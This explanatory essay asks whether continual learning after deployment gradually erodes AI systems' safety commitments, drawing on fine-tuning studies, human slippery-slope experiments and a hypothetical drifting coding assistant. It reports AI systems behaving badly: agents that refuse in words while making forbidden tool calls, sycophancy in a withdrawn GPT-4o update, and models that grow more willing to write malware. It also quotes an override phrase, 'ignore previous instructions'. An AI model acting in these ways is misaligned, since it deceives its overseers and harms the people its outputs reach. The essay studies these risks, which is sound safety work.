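# Can continual learning erode an AI system's safety commitments through small steps?

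## How a deployed AI system keeps learning, and what counts as a safety commitment

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system's release. The developer may retrain the system on what users did, or the system may build up a store of notes or acquire new tools. Without continual learning, a coding assistant last trained in January would not know about a software library published in March, and it would repeat a mistake in a company's code however often the staff corrected it. But continual learning may also weaken behaviour that the developer deliberately built in, such as refusing to write malware, and may do so too gradually for any single change to look serious.

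### Where the learning goes

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful text. What the model has learned is spread across all the weights, so training on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in toy networks over 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, and they still see it in modern language models.

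Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it for ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal can measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users liked it. Scores for whether users liked an answer depend partly on their reactions, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted line of code or an irritated follow-up message.

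Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They leave an original block of weights W unchanged and train a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 numbers to train instead of nearly 17 million. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Like a sticky note, the adapter can be removed later if the developer has kept it separate.

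A system with stored memory writes text to a file or database without changing the model's weights. In a later session, software adds the relevant pieces of that text to the model's input along with the user's request.

Memory is the most common way for a deployed AI system to keep learning today. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) lists it among the mechanisms already in wide use and describes changes to the weights after release as still under research. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context, meaning the text a model has before it when it answers. But changing the weights after release is becoming practical. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, ships a retrained model as often as every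 five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model of 27 billion parameters access to its own weights while blocking every ordinary training method. The model chose new values by its own reasoning, and one of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 maths problems it had not seen. Each session started again from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate from one session to the next.

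The term "continual learning" has a narrow and a wide sense. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses it only for changes to a model's weights and treats memory as just looking up information. Pacchiardi and colleagues include memory. The wide sense is more useful for the question of erosion, because malware does the same harm whether the change that let it through was in the weights or in a text file.

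### Why a test made before release goes out of date

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a government institute that tests a model M and writes a report on it, after which the public uses M. If the developer later releases a new version, that version can be tested separately. Under continual learning, the public uses M′, then M″, and so on, while the report still describes M. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point at Davos in early 2026, in remarks that Transformer quotes. She said that machine learning students are taught that mixing training with testing is almost a sin, and that a model that learns in use does exactly that, so the earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

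If only the memory grows, the weights remain those of M, but behaviour depends on both M and what the memory contains. A test with an empty memory therefore covers the system only as it is on its first day. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, considers whether testers could address this by making up a large memory before release. They could, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of real work.

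An out-of-date test result is no longer good evidence about the present system, but it doesn't show that the system has become less safe. M″ may be as safe as M, or safer. The same essay lists quick correction among the benefits of continual learning, because a developer who sees a failure in use can soon retrain the system on it.

### Commitments, drift and erosion

Judging whether a system has become worse requires knowing what it was supposed to do. A safety commitment is a stable tendency, intended by the developer and tested before release, to refuse, avoid or report a specified kind of harm. The term refers to a pattern of behaviour that testers can check for, and does not imply that the system has made a promise or has an inner life.

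An update is one change to the system made by continual learning, such as a new set of weights or a new batch of memories. Drift is a change in behaviour, in any direction, that accumulates over several updates. Erosion is drift toward tolerating harms that the system was meant to refuse and used to refuse.

Suppose a nurse asks a model to define the lethal dose of morphine. In March the model declines, and in September it answers. No safety commitment has eroded, because the developer never meant the model to refuse legitimate clinical questions. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly refuses, has fallen, which is an improvement. The morphine question is one of the examples in *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models that includes instructions for writing medically safe questions full of words like "overdose" and "fatal". On ordinary medical questions,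 the over-refusal rate has little room to fall. *HealMed* (2026) covers four commercial models answering open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses in each. GPT-4o refused outright in 0.44% of cases, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and GPT-5.4 in 0.06%, or about two of 3,600 responses.

A developer may also reduce refusals on purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training a model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits, instead of simply complying or refusing. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or building explosives. After such training, evaluators can learn little about the model's commitments from counting refusals and have to examine what its answers contain.

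Harm can also grow while a model keeps refusing in words. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models as agents, with tools they could call to query a database or export a document. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same run it called the tools for querying clinical data and exporting documents in forbidden ways. Even when the researchers added an instruction to check authorisation before any call, they counted 219 runs in which a model refused in words but attempted a forbidden action.

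In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Command R's low figure overstates its safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the prompts also explicitly mention the tools, so wording may account for some of the gap between chat and tool use.

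Neither study involved learning after release. Both found gaps in what frozen models had learned, which don't count as erosion because erosion requires that the system once refused. An example of erosion would be an agent that at release refused both to discuss pulling patient records and to pull them, but forty updates later runs the query while still saying no. A tester who read only the text would miss the change.

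### Bounded and readable updates

How far safety commitments can erode, and whether anyone can detect it, depends on the kind of update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that was extensively tested before release. Let d measure the difference in behaviour between two versions, and let v₀ be the tested version and vₙ the version after n updates. Updates are bounded if d(v₀, vₙ) stays below some limit B for every n. Keeping each update small does not guarantee such a limit. If each update moves the system by at most ε, the system can end up as far as nε from the tested version, and nε grows without limit as n increases.

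A true bound caps the total loss however long the learning goes on, and if B is small enough, even the worst version of the system that learning could produce is acceptable. Choosing d is difficult. Engineers can easily limit how far the weights move, but a small movement may greatly change what the model refuses. Likewise, a memory limited to fifty lines can still hold a single line that greatly changes the model's behavior.

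The essay also distinguishes legible updates, which a person can read, from inscrutable ones. Text notes are the standard example of legible updates, and changed weights are the standard example of inscrutable ones. A reviewer can read a note, filter it out before the system stores it, or delete it afterwards. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses. The developer can restore an older copy, but then loses everything else the system has learned since. Matching text to legible updates and weights to inscrutable ones is only approximate, because some changes to weights may turn out to be interpretable, and some designs store memories as neural activations, which people can't read.

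A readable memory helps prevent erosion only if reading it reveals the problem. The note "This user is a penetration tester" is harmless and may well be true. But three hundred similar notes, in a memory shared by many copies of an agent, might change how the agent treats every request about software exploits, even though a reviewer could reasonably have approved each one. Still, once someone suspects a problem, a text memory is far easier to diagnose and undo.

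According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems whose updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, but they might if open-source developers released such systems first and these proved much more capable.

### The CodeBot example

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates erosion with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators ask it for malware, and it refuses and explains why. After release, its weights update according to whether users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users push back when it refuses, saying they are security professionals who need the code for penetration testing (attacking a client's system with permission to find its weak points). Many of them are telling the truth. Others type "ignore previous instructions" because they are annoyed and want to get on with their work. If the updates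 aim to satisfy users, CodeBot becomes a little more likely to give way after pushback each time, and over thousands of interactions its refusal threshold moves even though nobody has attacked the system.

Suppose, as an illustration, that CodeBot in effect refuses any request that looks more than 5% likely to be misuse, and that each update raises this threshold by a tenth of a percentage point. After a hundred updates the threshold is 15%, and CodeBot grants requests that look between 5% and 15% likely to be misuse, which the evaluators saw it refuse.

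The initiative attributes the shift to a pattern in the data, in which pushback usually comes from legitimate users. The incentive to give way is arguably stronger than this pattern implies. A criminal who obtains a working exploit is also a satisfied user, and the people whose systems the criminal breaks into can't give feedback, so the signal favours giving way in practically every case. The honest majority makes this harder to notice, because anyone who reads a sample of the conversations will mostly find professionals getting help with their jobs. Some of the shift may be welcome if CodeBot was too strict to begin with, but nothing in the user satisfaction signal would stop it at the right point.

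CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models. The nearest real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

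So user approval can outweigh a restraint in a real product, and the usual tests can miss this. The episode is weaker evidence for slow erosion, because it involved a single update whose effect was large enough to show almost immediately, and because flattery differs from carrying out a harmful request.

### The argument in premises

Stripped of the example, the case for concern has three premises:

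1. An ordinary update can slightly weaken a safety commitment without anyone intending it.
2. Over many updates these losses add up.
3. Nobody notices, because developers compare each version with the one before it and each difference is too small to raise an alarm.

If all three hold, a system can come to tolerate a harm it once refused, with no update along the way that looked serious.

The first premise is the easiest to check because a single update is enough to test it. Researchers measure a model's harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it carries out, before and after fine-tuning it on harmless data.

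The second needs a series of updates to the same system, because the losses might cancel out. Suppose each update changes the harmful compliance rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If the direction is random and independent each time, the typical net change after 100 updates is about 2 points, since random steps accumulate with the square root of their number. If every update raises the rate, the change is 20 points. The total change therefore depends heavily on whether the updates share a direction. CodeBot gives a reason to expect that they might, and studies of agents that learn from their own experience over many rounds can show whether they do.

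The third premise concerns developers at least as much as models. It depends on which versions companies compare, how noisy their tests are, and whether human reviewers get used to a slow decline. Experiments on people are relevant to the last of these. Jackson and colleagues mention checking each new version of Cursor's model for signs that it is worse than the previous one. Of the premises, the third is the one a developer can most easily make false, by keeping the tested version and comparing every later version with it.

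People commit or accept wrongdoing more readily when it grows gradually than when it comes all at once, which is called the slippery-slope effect. If something similar held for AI systems, many small updates would do more damage than one large update that led to the same place. The three premises do not include this claim, and they could be true even if it were false.

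## What experiments on people found about gradual and abrupt wrongdoing

Suppose an employee pads an expense claim by $5 in January and by $500 in December, and the same manager signs every claim. The employee is an actor whose wrongdoing has escalated, and the manager is an observer who has failed to notice it or to object. Psychologists have used "slippery slope" for both the actor's escalation and the observer's failure, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other. In continual learning, the actor is the AI system, and the observers are mainly the people at the developer who check each update before release.

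To show a slippery-slope effect, an experimenter has to compare people who reach a serious temptation through small steps with people who face the same temptation all at once. Escalation alone isn't enough evidence, because the employee might have padded a claim by $500 in January if given the chance, in which case the small claims made no difference. Some well-known experiments on dishonesty lack this comparison.

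### Observers who approve inflated estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied people who observe wrongdoing. In their first experiment, over 16 rounds, 76 people, mostly students, saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money in the jar. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

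The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw estimates that stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round, were already more than 10% too high in round 4, and also reached $14 in round 11. From round 11 to round 16, everyone saw the same estimates, so only the earlier rounds could explain a difference between the groups.

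The payments gave approvers a reason to overlook bad estimates, much as an auditor's fees might. Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved. The computer checked one estimate in ten, on average, and charged them $5 if they had approved one that was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate that was off by that much therefore earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so the financial incentive to approve it was only 6 cents.

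Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group 24%. In round 11, the figures were 26% and 3%. Approval in the abrupt group rose to 37% by round 16, so people may get used to a sudden change as well.

Gino and Bazerman found a gap in the same direction in three more experiments, in which they varied the task and the pay:

| Experiment | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approval after gradual change | Approval after abrupt change |
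| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76 | A share of each approved estimate, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in experiment 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in experiment 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

The rates for experiment 2 cover only rounds 11 and 12, because from round 13 the participants made their own estimates and earned money only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The small steps seem to have changed how much money people saw in the jar, but only by about a quarter of the $4 inflation, so participants can't have fully believed the figures they were signing. In experiment 3, people in the gradual group also decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and were less likely to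 complete a word stem such as "CH___" with a word like "cheat". Gino and Bazerman took this to mean that people in the gradual group had partly failed to notice the ethical side of the decision.

An approver who earns money by signing is partly a participant in the wrongdoing. Experiment 4 paid approvers for accuracy instead, which makes it the closest of the four experiments to the position of a conscientious safety reviewer. Approvers signed much less often, but the gap in approval between gradual and abrupt wrongdoing remained.

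Bazerman no longer stands by these results, which would otherwise be good laboratory support for the premise that reviewers miss a slow decline. In February 2025 he wrote that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the result of a representative study from the paper, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims." His statement appears on the website of Many Co-Authors, which Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes as an effort by a group of Gino's co-authors to review studies she led and help address concerns about them.

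Bazerman's statement gives no sample size or approval rates, so we can't tell whether the replication found a smaller effect or none. According to the website, Gino helped collect the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results. These facts don't show that anything was wrong with the data, but Bazerman can't settle the question by rerunning the analysis.

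The design is still useful because it holds the final material constant and varies only the path to it. A developer could copy it to test its own reviewers, but the published effect size may be a poor guide to how many reviewers the test needs. If the true effect is half as large, the test needs roughly four times as many reviewers to detect it, and there may be no effect at all.

### Standards that move with recent cases

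Observers' standards can also shift because the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues changed how often examples of a category appeared and recorded what people counted as belonging to it. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous requests as unethical. The shift occurred even when participants were warned about it or paid to resist it.

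The participants became stricter, which is close to the opposite of becoming tolerant. This suggests that someone who reviews a well-behaved AI model all day may start to flag harmless answers, and a developer who trained on those flags would raise the over-refusal rate. But if people judge each case against the recent mix of cases, a reviewer who sees more and more bad answers should become more lenient, which would help erosion go unnoticed. The size of each step may not matter, because a sudden increase in bad answers could also shift the reviewer's standard once the reviewer had seen enough of them.

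Expectations may have the opposite effect. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that observers expect someone who has done a minor wrong to commit graver ones later. A reviewer with that expectation would look harder at a model after its first small lapse. The finding is about what people believe, so it can't show that wrongdoers actually escalate. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, a paper on pay satisfaction and escalating misconduct, nevertheless cites it as empirical support that the moral slippery slope exists. Because belief in the slope is widely shared, people are likely to question evidence for it less, which is a reason to be careful with that evidence.

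### Actors who cheat more when the stakes grow slowly

The most direct evidence of a slippery-slope effect in people's own behaviour comes from *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of the paper's four experiments in detail. In that experiment, 73 college students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work from an answer sheet and took their winnings from an envelope. Hidden codes on the sheets let the researchers work out afterwards who had taken too much.

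One group could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in all three rounds. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and could earn $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For a gradual group, the pay per correct answer rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. The gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others.

Practice alone doesn't explain the difference, because the group with constant pay had just as many chances to practise cheating and faced the largest temptation from the start. The contrast between low and high pay doesn't explain it either, because the group that went from nothing to $2.50 experienced a larger contrast and cheated less. The gradual group differed in that its first opportunities to cheat were worth very little and were therefore easy to excuse.

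Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the reasoning people use to excuse acts that violate their own standards. Reeck and Ariely (2025) summarise the test of this explanation in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*. Just before their last opportunities to cheat, participants answered questions about how far they justified such behaviour. Those who had faced gradual changes tended to justify it more, and those who justified it more tended to cheat more. Welsh's team also reduced the effect by first having people write about an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it.

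The experiment with 73 students had only about 24 in each group, so a few heavy cheaters could strongly affect the result. The other three experiments add support, but the same team ran them. Across the social and behavioural sciences, only about half of published findings hold up when other researchers repeat the studies, and the effects usually shrink. Reeck and Ariely later reanalysed published data and found that gradual change made people more likely to end up cheating all the time. Their reanalysis adds another outcome, but it isn't a repeat of the experiments with new people.

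### Actors who take the large bribe at once

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found the reverse in a bidding game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students in the first experiment each played the head of a construction company. In each of five rounds, they had $50,000 to bid against a competitor for a contract worth $120,000, and the two companies split the contract if their bids were equal.

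Some players could secure an advantage in all later rounds by inviting the public official who awarded the contract to join them on a private holiday. Others could first invite the official to a banquet for a partial advantage, and later add the holiday for the full advantage. Both routes cost the same in total. The main result, which Jacobs quotes in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, was that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the option came abruptly.

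Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.82 does not mean that 4.82 times as many people bribed. For example, if 20% of the gradual group had offered the holiday, that ratio would mean about 55% of the abrupt group did.

Three further experiments showed the same pattern, including one with real money and one in which other participants, instead of a computer, played the competitor and the official. Participants consistently rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so those who jumped to it knew what they were doing. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a single serious act is easier to reconcile with a good opinion of oneself than two acts in a row. *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article that two of the researchers co-wrote, raises another possibility, that a golden opportunity makes people feel they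 are finally getting what they deserve. The article leaves open which explanation is right.

The self-image explanation has lost some of its supporting evidence. A 2008 study found that people cheated less on a task after listing the Ten Commandments, supposedly because the reminder made it harder to cheat and still feel honest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants could not reproduce this result. The bribery result could still be sound even if the self-image explanation is wrong.

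### How both results could be right

In the bribery game, players on the gradual route faced a second corrupt choice only if they had already committed one corrupt act. In the maths experiment, everyone reached the $2.50 round, whether or not they had cheated for 25 cents.

A gate can produce a cliff by arithmetic alone. Suppose every player accepts any corrupt offer with probability p, whatever has happened before. In the abrupt group a share p offers the holiday. In the gradual group a player has to say yes twice, so the share is p². The ratio of the odds is then

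[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [p² / (1 − p²)] = 1 + 1/p.

With p at 50%, the odds of severe bribery are 3 times higher in the abrupt group, and with p at 26%, they are about 4.8 times higher, even though nothing in the players' psychology favours a jump. This artefact is smaller with real players, because they differ, and those who would accept the banquet are probably also the ones who would accept the holiday. The arithmetic applies if the researchers count players who turn down the banquet as not having bribed severely. If they leave those players out, the result is stronger evidence of a cliff, because the remaining players have already shown that they are open to bribery.

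The experiments also differ in the size and clarity of their steps. Taking an extra 25 cents for a maths problem is easy to dismiss as minor. A banquet for the official who awards the contract is plainly a bribe, so a player who takes this small step already has to accept doing wrong, and gains only part of the advantage. This suggests that gradual wrongdoing needs a first step so minor or ambiguous that people hardly notice it, and that an openly corrupt first step may instead put them on guard. In the Association for Psychological Science's account, Köbis also says that people may be reluctant to act corruptly again and again when the decisions come in rapid succession. The result might have been different with a week between the banquet and the holiday.

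The two teams also measured different things. People can cheat on maths problems by varying amounts, and small excuses can add up to a larger total, whereas severe bribery was a single yes-or-no decision. Both results can be right, since wrongdoing may grow gradually in some settings and happen abruptly in others. An experiment that varied both the gate and the size of the first step within one game could show how much each contributes.

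### Escalation without a comparison

A much-cited 2016 brain-imaging study by Garrett, Sharot and colleagues examined only escalation. Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies and could gain by misleading the partner. The 80 participants began with small lies and told larger ones as the experiment went on (Sharot and Garrett, *Why being dishonest is a slippery slope*, 2016). The jar was presented 60 times over the course of this escalation (PBS NewsHour, *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying*, 2016). The lies grew only when they benefited the liar. People also lied when only the partner stood to gain, but that dishonesty stayed constant.

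The researchers scanned 25 of the participants. According to Live Science's *Lies Breed Lies*, the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded markedly less to self-serving lies as the trials went on. This fits the idea that lying feels less bad with repetition, but the amygdala is involved in many emotions, so its activity doesn't directly measure guilt.

Reeck and Ariely point out that the opportunities to lie in this study came in random order and did not grow. The study also had no group that faced a large temptation without the earlier small ones. It therefore gives evidence that repeated self-serving dishonesty can escalate on its own, but no evidence that small steps lead to greater dishonesty than a sudden large temptation does.

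In Reeck and Ariely's pilot experiment, people switched to dishonesty at very different times, which matters when plotting averages. The 36 students saw 100 brief displays of dots and had to report which side of a diagonal line had more. The answer "right" paid 5 cents and "left" half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. People in a pre-test had agreed unanimously that the task was to answer correctly. By the end, 19 of the 36 students had switched to giving the profitable answer every time. The earliest switch came on the third trial and the latest on the 89th. After switching, their response time on trials where honesty cost money fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds.

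The quicker answers could mean that the students' consciences no longer troubled them, as Reeck and Ariely think, or that the students had worked out that looking at the dots no longer benefited them. Either way, the group average could rise smoothly even if many individuals changed abruptly, each at a different moment. Similarly, an AI system's harmful compliance rate might rise gradually over forty updates while the system suddenly and completely stops refusing one narrow kind of request after another. A tester would see this only by following the same requests from version to version.

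Reeck and Ariely support the earlier finding of escalation, but not quite independently, since Ariely was also one of Garrett's co-authors. They also cite Effron and colleagues, who found that people cheat more when they believe it is their last chance, probably to avoid regretting a missed opportunity. In a short experiment with a known end, this could make dishonesty rise in the final trials even if earlier cheating did not lead to more cheating.

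### What may carry over to AI systems

Nearly all of these explanations depend on a person having a feeling that fades, a self-image to protect or an excuse that makes the next act easier. The effects vary even among people. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* found that rationalising promoted further misconduct more in people for whom being moral was less important to their identity. It is unknown whether language models have anything that plays these roles, so the human results can suggest ideas to test but are a poor basis for predictions.

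Comparing the escalating liars in the study of penny-jar advice with CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that gives way to its users a little more after each update, can mislead. CodeBot gives way for the user's benefit, and dishonesty in the study did not grow when participants lied purely for someone else's benefit. Treating the training reward as CodeBot's own benefit stretches the comparison, because that reward is only a score, while the participants received money they could spend.

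Reinforcement learning could still produce a slippery-slope effect without guilt or excuses. It can reward only the answers a model produces, so if a model never writes working malware, a single round of training on requests for malware may change little. But if earlier updates have made the model more likely to write borderline code, it may begin to comply with some more serious requests. If users approve of those answers, the next update makes them more common. Gradual training could therefore lead a model to write malware when a single abrupt round might not. This argument doesn't apply when a developer trains on ready-made example answers, because these can include compliance with serious requests from the start.

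The gate in the bribery game has no counterpart in such training, because a model does not decide whether to accept an update as a player decides whether to accept the banquet. A task can still contain a gate. For example, an agent that must open a restricted folder before exporting the files inside has to commit a minor violation before a serious one, and it may stop at the first.

Gino and Bazerman discuss an idea from earlier research that people use their past actions as benchmarks, so that conduct only slightly worse than last time seems acceptable. The two main forms of continual learning differ in whether they give a system a record of its past actions. Changing a model's weights does not by itself give it a record that it complied with a similar request last month. An agent with stored memory may have such a record, for instance a note that it exported a patient table without a ticket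 in March and that the user was satisfied. Once that note is in the model's input, the earlier violation can serve as a precedent. Findings about people who commit wrongdoing themselves may therefore fit agents with memories better than retrained models, even if the note does not affect the model as a memory affects a person.

### What may carry over to reviewers

The staff who approve updates are people, so findings about observers apply to them more directly, as far as those findings hold. But participants in the penny-jar experiments made each decision in a few seconds and could not look back at round 1, whereas a reviewer can open the first released version's test results if the company has kept them. Reviewers also work in teams, and Gino and Bazerman suggest that shared responsibility might make people more tolerant, since each can assume that somebody else will check.

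Reviewers' incentives may matter as well. A company that wants to ship a new version every few hours gives its reviewers a reason to approve, even if nobody intends it. Those reviewers are then closer to the people in experiment 1 than to those in experiment 4, who earned money only by being right.

Human habituation may not apply when a developer uses a language model to grade answers. A grader that receives each answer with no record of earlier ones has no previous rounds to get used to. But its standards can still shift if the developer also updates the grader or includes recent verdicts in its input as examples. A grader given recent verdicts is much like a person who judges each case by the last few.

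### Hypotheses that could fail

The experiments on people suggest six hypotheses about AI systems and the people who review them. Before testing a hypothesis, a developer should decide what size of difference would matter, say 5 percentage points, and collect enough cases to detect it. Otherwise, if a small test shows no difference, the developer could wrongly conclude that the hypothesis is false.

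1. A model that trains on examples in rising order of severity, over many updates, will afterwards carry out more grave requests than a copy that trains on the same examples in one update. The hypothesis fails if the rates are equal or the copy's is higher. (The experimental arms for this comparison need some care, so that the two models differ only in the path.)

2. That difference will be larger when training rewards the model's own answers than when the model learns from ready-made ones. If the two differences are the same, the argument that small steps bring graver answers within reach of a reward is wrong or unimportant.

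3. An agent that has just committed a minor violation will go on to a grave one less often than an agent that meets the grave opportunity directly. Only runs in which the agent took the minor step count, which removes the arithmetic of the gate. This is a demanding prediction, because those runs are probably the more compliant ones to begin with. A rate equal to or above that of the direct opportunity would refute it.

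4. An agent whose memory contains notes of its own minor violations will carry out more grave requests than the same agent with notes that attribute the identical acts to another system. If both sets of notes raise the rate equally, the agent is following examples in its input, and it makes no difference whose acts they were.

5. Reviewers who have judged a long series of slowly worsening versions will approve the last one more often than reviewers who have judged an equally long series of unchanged versions and then see that same last one. This is the penny-jar design applied to updates, and after the failed replication there is a real chance that it will show nothing. Reviewers could still miss erosion in that case, but the developer would have to look for the cause in noisy tests or a poor choice of comparison.

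6. As the share of harmful answers in their work rises, reviewers will rate a fixed set of borderline answers as less serious. The developer can mix the same borderline answers into each batch without telling the reviewers which they are. If the ratings of those answers stay where they were, the reviewers' standard has not moved.

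## What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless material, such as customer emails, can weaken the model's refusals even though nothing in the material concerns them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, 30 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after fine-tuning each model with one pass through a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

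After training on a collection named Alpaca, the harmful compliance rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Another collection, Dolly, raised the rates from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. The researchers used the same standing instructions before and after training, and they trained Llama-2 with the officially recommended settings, so neither of these explains the rise. (The paper is better known for showing that a handful of harmful examples removes refusals much more thoroughly.)

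Refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories in every harmless fine-tuning run that the paper breaks down by category. The researchers suspected that the original safety training had covered these subjects less well, or that the models' pretraining text caused the difference. An average over all 11 categories understates how much refusals weakened in these four.

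Later work found the same effect with other models and data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for example, reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models complied with harmful requests more often after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. There is therefore good evidence that an ordinary update can weaken a safety commitment without anyone intending it. However, these experiments updated each model only once, so they can't show whether the losses add up over successive updates.

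### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, taught models to generate code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. For each task they trained a LoRA adapter with three passes through 5,000 examples, then merged it into the weights before starting the next task. After each update they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons. A classifier made for HarmBench judged the answers.

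Three tasks can come in six orders, and the researchers ran all six. On average, harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B, from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 2.1% to 8.5% on Gemma-2-9B. For the two main models, Mistral and Llama, the rates (in %) went as follows, from the released model to the version after the third update:

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
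| Code, summaries, science | 52.1 → 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Code, science, summaries | 52.1 → 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1 → 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Summaries, science, code | 52.1 → 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 52.1 → 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
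| Science, code, summaries | 52.1 → 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |

No order brought either model back to its starting level. Gemma also ended higher in every order, at between 5.8% and 15.4%.

Mistral already complied with half of the requests at release, so that half can't count as erosion. As a share of the requests each model refused at release, the net loss of refusals was about 35% for Mistral, 29% for Llama and 7% for Gemma. By this measure Mistral lost slightly more than Llama, although its compliance rate rose by fewer percentage points.

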